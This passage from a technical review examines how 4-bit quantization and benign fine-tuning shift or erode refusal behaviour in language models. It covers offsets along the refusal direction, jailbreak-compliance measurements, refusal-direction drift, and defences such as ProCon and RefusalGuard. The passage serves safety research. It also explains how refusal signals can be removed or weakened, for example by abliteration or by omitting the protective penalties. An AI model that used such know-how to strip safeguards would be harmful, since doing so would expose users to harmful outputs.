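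Kaya reports that earlier research by Gong and colleagues (2024) compared how quantization and artificial perturbations of the same size affect general performance. They found similar effects in some model families but not in others.

### Threshold, noise or offset

We can use these results to compare the earlier explanations directly. The next table gives each shift as a multiple of the shift from the real error.

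| | Mirrored error | Half the error | Twice the error | Average of random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by a noise threshold | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or more | 1 |
| Predicted by an effect that grows with the square of the error | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| Predicted by a fixed offset | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Measured in Qwen2.5-3B | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Measured in Llama-3.2-3B | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.1 |

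Losing the refusal signal should make a model comply more, but Llama complied less. A BBP threshold also does not depend on the sign of the noise. If Llama had lost a different signal, such as the one through which jailbreaks work, the mirrored and random errors should have had the same effect, and on average they didn't.

The zero-mean noise that Xu and colleagues assume has the same problem. It flips individual decisions, but its effects do not depend on the sign of E.

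A fixed offset along the direction that a later layer reads fits much better. As derived earlier, this offset is proportional to the error and changes sign when the error does. It depends on the model and the prompts, so its sign can differ between models and between the forced and free starts. A small offset moves a proportional number of prompts across the decision boundary, which produces the nearly straight line.

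The measured mirror effects are less than half as large as a pure offset predicts. We can split each shift into a part that reverses with the error and a part that doesn't. The reversing part, half the difference between the real and mirrored results, is +4.6 points for Qwen2.5 and −7.0 for Llama. The non-reversing part, half their sum, is +1.6 and −3.3. If the non-reversing part is attenuation, which grows with the square of the error, doubling the error should have produced total shifts of +15.6 and −27.2. The measured shifts were +10.7 and −17.8, closer to the +9.2 and −14.0 that the reversing part alone predicts. The uncertainties are large, and the response may level off at large errors, but attenuation is not needed to explain these shifts.

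The offset also helps explain why zero-mean noise worked well in other experiments. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* found no preferred direction, but each decision it tested was between a different pair of tokens. A single rounding error can favour one token in one place and disfavour another elsewhere, so the offsets look like noise across the whole text. In a refusal test, the model makes nearly the same decision hundreds of times, so the offsets add up.

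### Movement along the refusal direction

If the offset lay along the refusal direction, the component of the activations along that direction should predict which copies behave differently. Kaya measured this component just before each model started generating its part of the reply. Negative changes in the table mean a weaker refusal signal.

| Qwen2.5-3B copy | Test | Change in the component | Shift in compliance |
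|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored error | forced start | +0.13 | −3.0 |
| Half the error | forced start | −0.36 | +2.7 |
| Real 4-bit copy | forced start | −0.80 | +6.2 |
| Twice the error | forced start | −2.16 | +10.7 |
| MXFP4 | forced start | −0.61 | −0.7 |
| Real 4-bit copy | free start | −1.42 | −2.3 |

The first four rows fit the prediction, but in the last two the signal weakened about as much or more without making the model comply more often. One of the Gaussian errors also lowered the component by 0.66 without increasing compliance. Across 15 copies, the correlation between the two changes was −0.44 and not significant.

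The component behaves more like an offset combined with attenuation. If we fit the reversing and non-reversing parts to the real and mirrored errors, they predict changes of −0.32 for half the error and −2.27 for twice the error, compared with measured changes of −0.36 and −2.16. Attenuation would also explain why random errors lower the component. Random errors may also weaken the compliance score, as in the toy model when both scores shrink together, so that the decision margin hardly changes. This is a guess, because Kaya did not measure a compliance score.

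Llama's results are harder to explain. The real error raised the component by 0.13 and the mirrored error lowered it by 0.13, as predicted. But doubling the error lowered it by 0.33, even though the copy with doubled error refused far more often. The correlation across 14 copies was −0.54, barely significant.

The behavioural results are therefore good evidence for an offset somewhere in the model, but the refusal direction at one layer does not capture it. The offset may act along another direction that also controls refusal, or later layers may change it before it affects the reply.

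Kadadekar's measurements also suggest that quantization preserved the refusal direction. In all the AWQ and GPTQ copies, its cosine with the original was above 0.97, and the cosine did not distinguish the copies that lost refusals from the others. An offset, like the shift calculated earlier, can change the replies without changing the cosine.

### Differences between quantizers

Different quantizers produce different rounding errors, so an offset should vary between them even at the same number of bits. AWQ reproduced most of Qwen2.5's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's (+1.0). GPTQ shifted Llama by −5.2 points, and the GPTQ-quantized Qwen2.5 was too damaged to test.

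Kaya found that GPTQ's error in Llama had a typical cosine of 0.32 with the ordinary rounding error and was about 1.2 times as large. If the rest of the GPTQ error had no systematic effect, we would expect about 38% of the shift from ordinary rounding, or −3.9 points, which is close to the measured −5.2. The same calculation predicts almost no shift for MXFP4, because its error was nearly perpendicular to the ordinary rounding error. MXFP4 nevertheless shifted Llama by −16.0 points, which shows that errors that look unrelated can still shift a model in the same direction.

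The llama.cpp format Q4_K_M produced no significant shift in either model, with estimates of −1.2 points for Qwen2.5 and +2.5 for Llama. This agrees with Kadadekar's audit, where none of the six Q4_K_M copies changed by more than 3 points according to the judge. Extra precision alone doesn't explain Q4_K_M's stability, because a version of Kaya's main format with groups of 32 also uses 5.00 bits per weight and shifted Qwen2.5 by 4.1 points.

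### Checking a quantized copy

None of Kaya's measurements predicted which copies would shift, so a developer has to compare each copy with its original. A standard check of text prediction is not enough. In the copy of Llama with half the rounding error, the average loss per token rose by only 0.005, a 0.5% increase in perplexity that few developers would notice, but the model's compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points.

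The test also needs enough prompts. If 18% of labels change between the original and the 4-bit copy, as they did in Qwen2.5 and Llama with a forced start, the 95% interval around a net shift measured on 100 prompts is about 8 points either way. At that rate of change, a tester needs about 560 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift. Testing an 8-bit copy on the same prompts shows how many labels change even when the overall rate stays the same.

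Prompts near the decision boundary are the most informative. In one decision model, Blagojevich and Sunderland found that questions the original answered with less than 70% confidence made up 16% of the test but 86% to 100% of the changed decisions. Jailbreaks and forced openings can provide such cases for refusal. Harmless prompts are also necessary, because without them Llama's lower compliance would look like an improvement.

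Kadadekar proposes a quicker screen based on how a model words its refusals. Copies that refused less often also opened their refusals in more varied ways. A score combining four measures of wording flagged all ten copies with a serious or nearly serious hidden loss of refusal and marked 23 of 45 copies as low risk. But Kadadekar chose the measures and cutoffs using the same copies, and the screen still requires replies to harmful prompts, so it saves little over counting the refusals directly.

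When a copy fails the test, the simplest remedy is to use more bits. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies shifted significantly after correction, but the 8-bit AWQ results in *Q-resafe* are a reason to test 8-bit copies too. Another option is to retrain the copy with the original model's replies as the preferred ones. In *Q-resafe*, Chen and colleagues reduced the attack success rate of a 4-bit Llama-2 from 42.2% to 1.8% by updating the 60% of weights that mattered most for safety. Updating only the top 20% left the rate at 13.9%.

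Kaya's three models have at most 4 billion parameters, and the largest models in the three audits have 7 or 8 billion. Larger models may be more stable, because Shewale and colleagues found wider margins relative to the noise in larger reward models. But wider margins do not rule out a shared offset, and none of these studies measured such an offset in a large chat model.

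## Why fine-tuning is not random noise

In Kaya's tests, 4-bit rounding made one model comply more often and another refuse more often. Fine-tuning usually weakens refusal, and even a small change to the weights can weaken it because training selects the direction of the change.

### The advantage of a directed change

Suppose a d × d matrix carries the refusal signal in a single rank-one term, s·uvᵀ. The update −s·uvᵀ cancels the signal and has norm s.

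As derived earlier, independent noise with standard deviation σ per entry typically changes the signal by only about σ. Changing the signal by s takes noise with a total norm of about s·d, because the noise is spread across all d² entries.

| Change to the matrix | Norm | Norm at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Directed update that cancels the signal | s | s |
| Random noise that hides the signal from PCA | s√d | 64s |
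| Random noise that typically changes the signal by s | s·d | 4,096s |

Even at 4,096s, the noise is as likely to strengthen the signal as to weaken it.

Abliteration removes what a matrix writes along the refusal direction r̂. If the matrix writes about equally in all directions, the norm of this change is 1/√d of the matrix's norm, or 1.6% at a width of d = 4,096. A typical 4-bit rounding error is nearly seven times larger, at 10.7% of the matrix's norm, but it changes what the matrix writes along r̂ by only about a tenth.

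The same reasoning applies to any small set of important directions. If an update to n weights points in a random direction, the expected share of its energy in a given k-dimensional subspace is k/n. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, so a 100-dimensional subspace would receive, on average, 0.0006% of a random update's energy.

### Evidence against random updates

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use this calculation as a null model of harmless fine-tuning. They measure damage by how much less likely the aligned model's own replies become. For a small update Δθ, the damage is approximately

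½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly each combination of weight changes alters the probabilities of those replies. The eigenvectors of F with large eigenvalues are the sensitive directions. If k directions have eigenvalue λ and all others have eigenvalue zero, a random update of length η does an expected damage of (k/n)·η²λ/2. An equally long update along one of the sensitive directions does damage of η²λ/2.

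Under this model, fine-tuning on an unrelated task should barely affect refusal. But Springer and colleagues cite experiments in which Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost refusals within five training steps on ordinary instruction data. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues report in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* that guard models, which classify content as safe or unsafe, can also lose all their safety alignment after fine-tuning on entirely benign data.

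Springer and colleagues also cite Wei and colleagues' finding that 3% of the weights are critical for safety, whereas removing a random 3% does little. This finding only shows that sensitive directions exist, which is already an assumption of the null model.

In a more direct comparison, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on several small datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the harmfulness of the models' replies to 520 AdvBench requests from 1 to 5. The "selected" instructions come from the same dataset as the random ones, but earlier researchers had used gradients to pick those likely to weaken safety.

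| Training data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, full | Llama, LoRA | Llama, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 selected instructions | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| 100 examples of bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
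| 100 harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Full fine-tuning on 100 selected instructions raised Llama's score to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for 100 random ones from the same source. The amount of data was the same, so the content of the examples must account for most of the difference.

Springer and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that some degradation is unavoidable. Llama's score did not rise when they trained adapters on summaries or maths problems. The same maths problems raised Qwen's score to 3.63, so the damage depends heavily on the model as well as the data.

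### How harmless examples can add up

The gradient of a linear layer shows why updates are not random. Each training example contributes a rank-one matrix, δᵢaᵢᵀ, where aᵢ is the layer's input and δᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. With a learning rate η, one step on several examples changes the layer's output on a harmful prompt x by

ΔWx = −η Σ δᵢ(aᵢᵀx)

If every example trains the model to open with an answer, the vectors δᵢ share a component that favours compliance. If activations on most prompts also point in similar directions, aᵢᵀx is positive for nearly every example, so the contributions add up. The total from 100 examples is then about 100 times the contribution of one, compared with about 10 times if the signs were random. Training thus produces a shared offset, as rounding error does, but the training data determines its sign.

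This simple picture depends only on the gradient at the start of training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) develops a related theory, in which alignment changes according to how the training data projects onto the difference between aligned and misaligned replies. The theory weights this projection by a kernel, which describes how training on one token affects the model's scores for others. It assumes that the kernel's relative structure stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, and the paper cites experiments that support this for full fine-tuning over limited periods.

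### How an orthogonal update can bend towards refusal

Springer and colleagues concentrate on a less obvious case, in which the first gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions. They argue that training can still damage refusal if three conditions hold, which together they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

- **Concentrated sensitivity:** a few eigenvalues of F are large, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
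- **Initial orthogonality:** the first fine-tuning gradient is nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions.
- **Curvature coupling:** as the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions.

To see how this works, let g be the gradient at the start and H the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. Training initially moves the weights with velocity −g. As they move, the gradient changes at the rate H(−g), so the velocity changes at the rate Hg. After a short time t, the weights have moved by

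θ(t) − θ(0) = −tg + (t²/2)Hg + …

Even if the term −tg has no component in the sensitive directions, Hg can have one, and the resulting movement in those directions grows with the square of the training time.

A model with two weights makes this concrete. The new task needs the weight x, refusal depends on the weight y, and both start at zero. Let the fine-tuning loss be

L = −x + cxy

The initial gradient is (−1, 0), so training changes only x at first. But once x is positive, lowering y also reduces the loss. For small t, x ≈ t and y ≈ −ct²/2. If the damage to refusal is y²/2, it is about c²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16.

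Springer and colleagues propose that damage grows with the fourth power of training time. Under this law, the damage halfway through training is only 6% of its final value, so refusal could appear stable and then fail quickly without crossing any threshold.

Real gradients are unlikely to be exactly orthogonal. If the initial gradient pushes y down at a small rate ε, then y is approximately −εt − ct²/2. The first term is larger until t = 2ε/c, and until then the damage grows as t² instead of t⁴.

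The proof of the law also has a gap. It subtracts an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small, so it does not guarantee any damage early in training. In the two-weight model, changing the damage from y²/2 to (y + cx²/2)²/2 keeps the same sensitive direction at the start, but the path x = t, y = −ct²/2 now follows the bottom of a curved valley. The damage is then zero to order t⁴, even though all three conditions hold. In an appendix, Springer and colleagues allow the sensitive directions to rotate, but they must then assume that the coupling outweighs the rotation. The failure they call inevitable therefore depends on more than the three conditions.

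They also did not measure the coupling, which they say would take too much computation. They did test for concentrated sensitivity and found that the eigenvalues of F fall off sharply. However, they estimated F from 100 safe replies after compressing each matrix's gradients to 4,096 numbers. If each reply contributes one gradient, at most 100 of the 4,096 eigenvalues can be nonzero in any model, so the method produces some of the low rank.

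They also calculated an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, for each fine-tuned model. With full fine-tuning, this score was higher for most of the damaging datasets than for the benign ones, but it did not clearly separate the selected instructions, which were among the most damaging. With LoRA, it had no clear relation to harmfulness. The score grows with the square of the update's size, so a high value can come from a large update as well as a badly directed one.

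### Measuring the drift

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked the refusal direction itself in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models for ten passes (epochs) through a mixture of logic problems and general dialogue. At each checkpoint, they recomputed the difference in means at every layer and measured its cosine similarity with the original direction.

The direction drifted steadily in all three models, fastest during the first epoch. In the Llama models, the drift tended to increase with depth. In Qwen2, it was largest in the middle layers but still strong near the output. Sampling error also lowers the cosines used to measure this drift, but it should be about the same at every checkpoint, so it can't easily explain a continuing decline.

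Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, made more detailed measurements while training Llama-3.1-8B on just ten harmful examples. They started from a cone of refusal directions in the original model and let the columns of a matrix B₀ be an orthonormal basis for its span. For an activation h on a harmful prompt, the length of B₀ᵀh measures how strongly the prompt activates these directions. They also recomputed the basis during training, as Bₜ, and defined drift as

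1 − (1/k)·‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖*

where k is the number of directions and ‖ ‖* is the sum of the singular values. The drift is zero if the two subspaces are identical and one if they are perpendicular. With a single direction, it is one minus the absolute cosine.

As training went on, harmful prompts activated the original directions less, and the subspace that separates harmful from harmless prompts drifted, while attack success rose. This happened both with LoRA and with representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which leaves the weights frozen and trains small edits to the activations.

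They also measured interference, which is the length of the task-driven change's projection onto the refusal subspace divided by the length of the whole change. For a random change, we would expect about √(k/d), which is 0.035 for k = 5 directions and a width of d = 4,096. Interference rose sharply during training, as it would if the updates increasingly acted on refusal directly.

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning tends to pull a model back towards an earlier stage. On this view, the large early phases of training establish dominant behaviours, and safety training moves the model only a short distance from them. The study uses the training history to define a reversion direction, which points towards the earlier behaviour, and measures the cosine between this direction and the change in activations during harmless fine-tuning.

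The cosine was 0.43 after a single update and 0.65 by step 20, so this one direction's share of the change's squared length rose from 18% to 42%. In all 24 combinations of run and step, the cosine exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions. This is a weak test because it treats activations as isotropic. A change in activations could have a large cosine with any direction in which activations vary strongly, even one unrelated to safety.

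The timing of the drift bears on the dispute about curvature. A cosine of 0.43 after one update means that the first step already moved the activations towards the earlier behaviour. The cited losses of refusal within five steps and the fast drift in the first epoch also suggest that the gradient overlaps directly with the safety directions. Curvature may still matter later, and an activation direction is not the same as a sensitive direction in the weights. But the theory's most distinctive case, in which training starts out orthogonal to safety, does not seem to describe these experiments.

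### Holding the refusal direction in place

If drift causes the loss of refusal, preventing it should preserve refusal. Du and colleagues tested this with a method called ProCon, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + α Σ |r̂ᵀxₜ − r̂ᵀx₀|

Here x₀ is an activation in the original model, xₜ is the same activation during training, and the sum runs over all layers and all tokens of the target replies. The penalty holds fixed how strongly each training example activates the original refusal direction, and leaves the model free to change in other directions.

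With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the penalty usually reduced both the drift and the safety loss without hurting performance on the new task. With α at 1 or 2, the model became even safer but learned less of the task. Du and colleagues then applied a strong penalty only at the beginning, when the drift is fastest, and added 1,000 safety examples to the training data. They report that this greatly reduced the safety risk and preserved the gains on the task.

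The penalty's effect depends on the training examples. An offset that all prompts share also appears on harmless examples, so the penalty can prevent it. A change that affects only harmful prompts adds nothing to the penalty unless the training data contains such prompts. This may be one reason the safety examples helped, although they also teach refusal directly.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's RefusalGuard applies a similar constraint to ReFT by penalising the squared length of each activation edit within the refusal subspace. They compared it with ordinary LoRA and two other methods that protect safety by changing internal representations, Circuit Breaker and RepBend. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on ten harmful examples.

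| Method | ASR, AdvBench | ASR, DirectHarm4 | ASR, JailbreakBench | Maths accuracy (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 70.5% | 69.0% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Circuit Breaker | 23.0% | 21.5% | 27.0% | 73.0% |
| RepBend | 12.0% | 10.5% | 14.5% | 70.5% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 67.0% |

Each safer method scored lower in maths. The same was true in Gemma-2-9B, where RefusalGuard cut attack success from 67.5–74% with LoRA to 1–3%, but also cut maths accuracy from 70.5% to 60.4%. Accuracy on two other tests was about six points lower in both models.

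Asif and Mohammadi Amiri attribute the lower accuracy to the restriction on learning. But in this test the models trained only on harmful examples, so the penalty could not have stopped them from learning mathematics. The cause may instead be ReFT, or edits that the penalty pushed into directions used for other abilities.

The very low attack success rates also conflict with the study's harmfulness ratings. On AdvBench, 98.7% of Gemma's replies with RefusalGuard counted as refusals, yet 22.6% received the highest harmfulness rating of 5, compared with 67% with LoRA. RefusalGuard helped by both measures, but the ratings suggest it prevented about two-thirds of the most harmful replies rather than nearly all.

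In the reversion study, blocking movement along the reversion direction lowered harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5% after 100 steps, with little loss of task performance. This is better evidence for the direction's role than the cosines are, because it tests what happens without the movement. However, the final cosine was −0.21, so the intervention also moved the model somewhat further from the earlier behaviour than it had been at the start, which may account for some of the improvement. The paper does not claim that this is the only direction that affects safety.

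A similar approach works against emergent misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) identified a small set of internal features that control the misaligned behaviour and discouraged the model from strengthening them during fine-tuning. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six training domains.

These results make it likely that movement along a few directions causes much of the damage. Random noise of the same size would put very little of its energy along them, so blocking those directions would hardly matter. The methods protect a model only if the person who fine-tunes it uses them. They can help a careful developer, or a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but someone who wants to remove refusal from downloaded weights can leave out the penalty.

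### Spikes that appear and disappear during training

Random matrix theory can still describe training when noise in the data finds its way into the weights. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, solved a model in which training first produces a spike and then hides it again. A square weight matrix A starts out random and learns from inputs X and noisy targets

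Y = θvvᵀX + Z

where θvvᵀ is the signal and Z is random noise. After training for a time t, the weights are

A(t) = A(0)e^(−tS) + A(∞)(I − e^(−tS)), with S = XXᵀ

The matrix A(∞) contains the full signal plus the noise the model has fitted. If the inputs have strength λ along some direction, then by time t the model has learned a share 1 − e^(−λ²t) of the final weights for that direction. The model therefore learns more slowly along directions where the inputs are weak. The final weights for these directions are also noisier, because fitting the same noise in the targets takes larger weights.

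In the main example, λ is 1 in half the directions and 0.1 in the other half. The table shows how training proceeds, with noise measured relative to its final level in the strong directions.

| Time | Signal learned, strong inputs | Signal learned, weak inputs | Fitted noise, strong inputs | Fitted noise, weak inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
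| 100 | 100% | 63% | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Early in training, the model learns the signal from the strong inputs while the random starting weights fade, and a spike separates from the bulk of the eigenvalues. Later, noise from the weak inputs widens the bulk until it covers the spike. Coeurdoux and colleagues studied the eigenvalues of A + Aᵀ and found that the signal strength θ needed for a visible spike falls to a minimum of 1.69 during training. By their formulas, it then rises to about 6.5. A signal with θ = 6 is therefore visible only for a limited time, while one below 1.69 never appears and one above about 6.5 stays visible after it emerges. If all inputs are equally strong, a spike never disappears once it emerges.

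When the spike disappears, only recovery by PCA fails. In the simulated matrices of width 500, the fitted noise along v has a standard deviation of about 0.3, compared with a signal of 6.

*Spectral phase transitions and trainability* reaches a different result for longer training because its linear model learns from unlimited data without noise. Each step of size ε moves the weight matrix a fraction ε of the way towards its target, which multiplies the contribution of the random starting weights by 1 − ε. At step sizes below 1, the bulk only shrinks, so a spike stays visible once it emerges. With starting weights of standard scale and twice as many columns as rows, the spike takes six steps to emerge at ε = 0.1 and 61 steps at ε = 0.01.

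The spike in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* is transient in another sense, because it is visible only within a range of step sizes. If the starting weights are twice as large, for example, the signal is visible after a single step only for ε between 0.63 and 2.47. Larger steps overshoot the target and enlarge the bulk again. The two models suggest that long training hides a spike only if the model keeps fitting noise.

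### Attention layers and chat models

Coeurdoux and colleagues also trained small nonlinear networks on the same kind of data. In a two-layer network, spikes appeared in both layers at about the same time and later disappeared. In a model with a single attention layer, the result depended on the matrix.

In an attention layer, the query and key matrices determine how much each token draws on the others, and the value matrix determines what information each token passes along. Only the value matrix reproduced the full pattern. Its outliers were present from t = 2 to t = 50 and had vanished by t = 300. At t = 10, their overlap with the signal was about 0.47. The maximum is about 0.5, because the signal produces a pair of outliers that share it. The query matrix had a weaker overlap of about 0.23, which declined slowly.

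The key matrix also developed outliers, but they overlapped with the signal no more than random directions did. Coeurdoux and colleagues attribute the difference to where the matrices sit in the layer. The value matrix affects the output linearly, while queries and keys act through the softmax function, which turns their scores into weights. An outlier in a key matrix is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned a particular behaviour, and outliers in the attention layers of chat models might mislead an auditor in the same way.

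These networks start from random weights and learn one rank-one signal, whereas fine-tuning a chat model starts from structured weights that already produce refusals. The spike in these networks comes from the new task, so its disappearance does not show what happens to an older behaviour. Noise also builds up slowly. In the main example, the weak directions learn a hundred times more slowly than the strong ones. Many fine-tuning runs stop after one or a few passes through the data, and the full fine-tunes that Xie and Alanwar studied were far too weak to produce a spike above the pretrained weights.

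We can adapt the linear model to fine-tuning by putting a refusal signal s·uvᵀ into the starting weights and training on a task whose targets do not include it. If v is one of the principal directions of the new inputs, with strength λ, the old signal shrinks to

s·e^(−λ²t)

At t = 10, less than 0.01% of the signal remains if λ = 1, but 90% remains if λ = 0.1. The norm of the total change never exceeds s, and the loss occurs even if the new data contains no noise. This calculation exaggerates the danger for a chat model, because its existing weights already give good answers to many ordinary prompts, so training would change them less. But it shows how fine-tuning can erase a signal without first hiding it in a bulk. The rate depends on how strongly the new data activates v, and if the data never activates v, training leaves the old signal unchanged.
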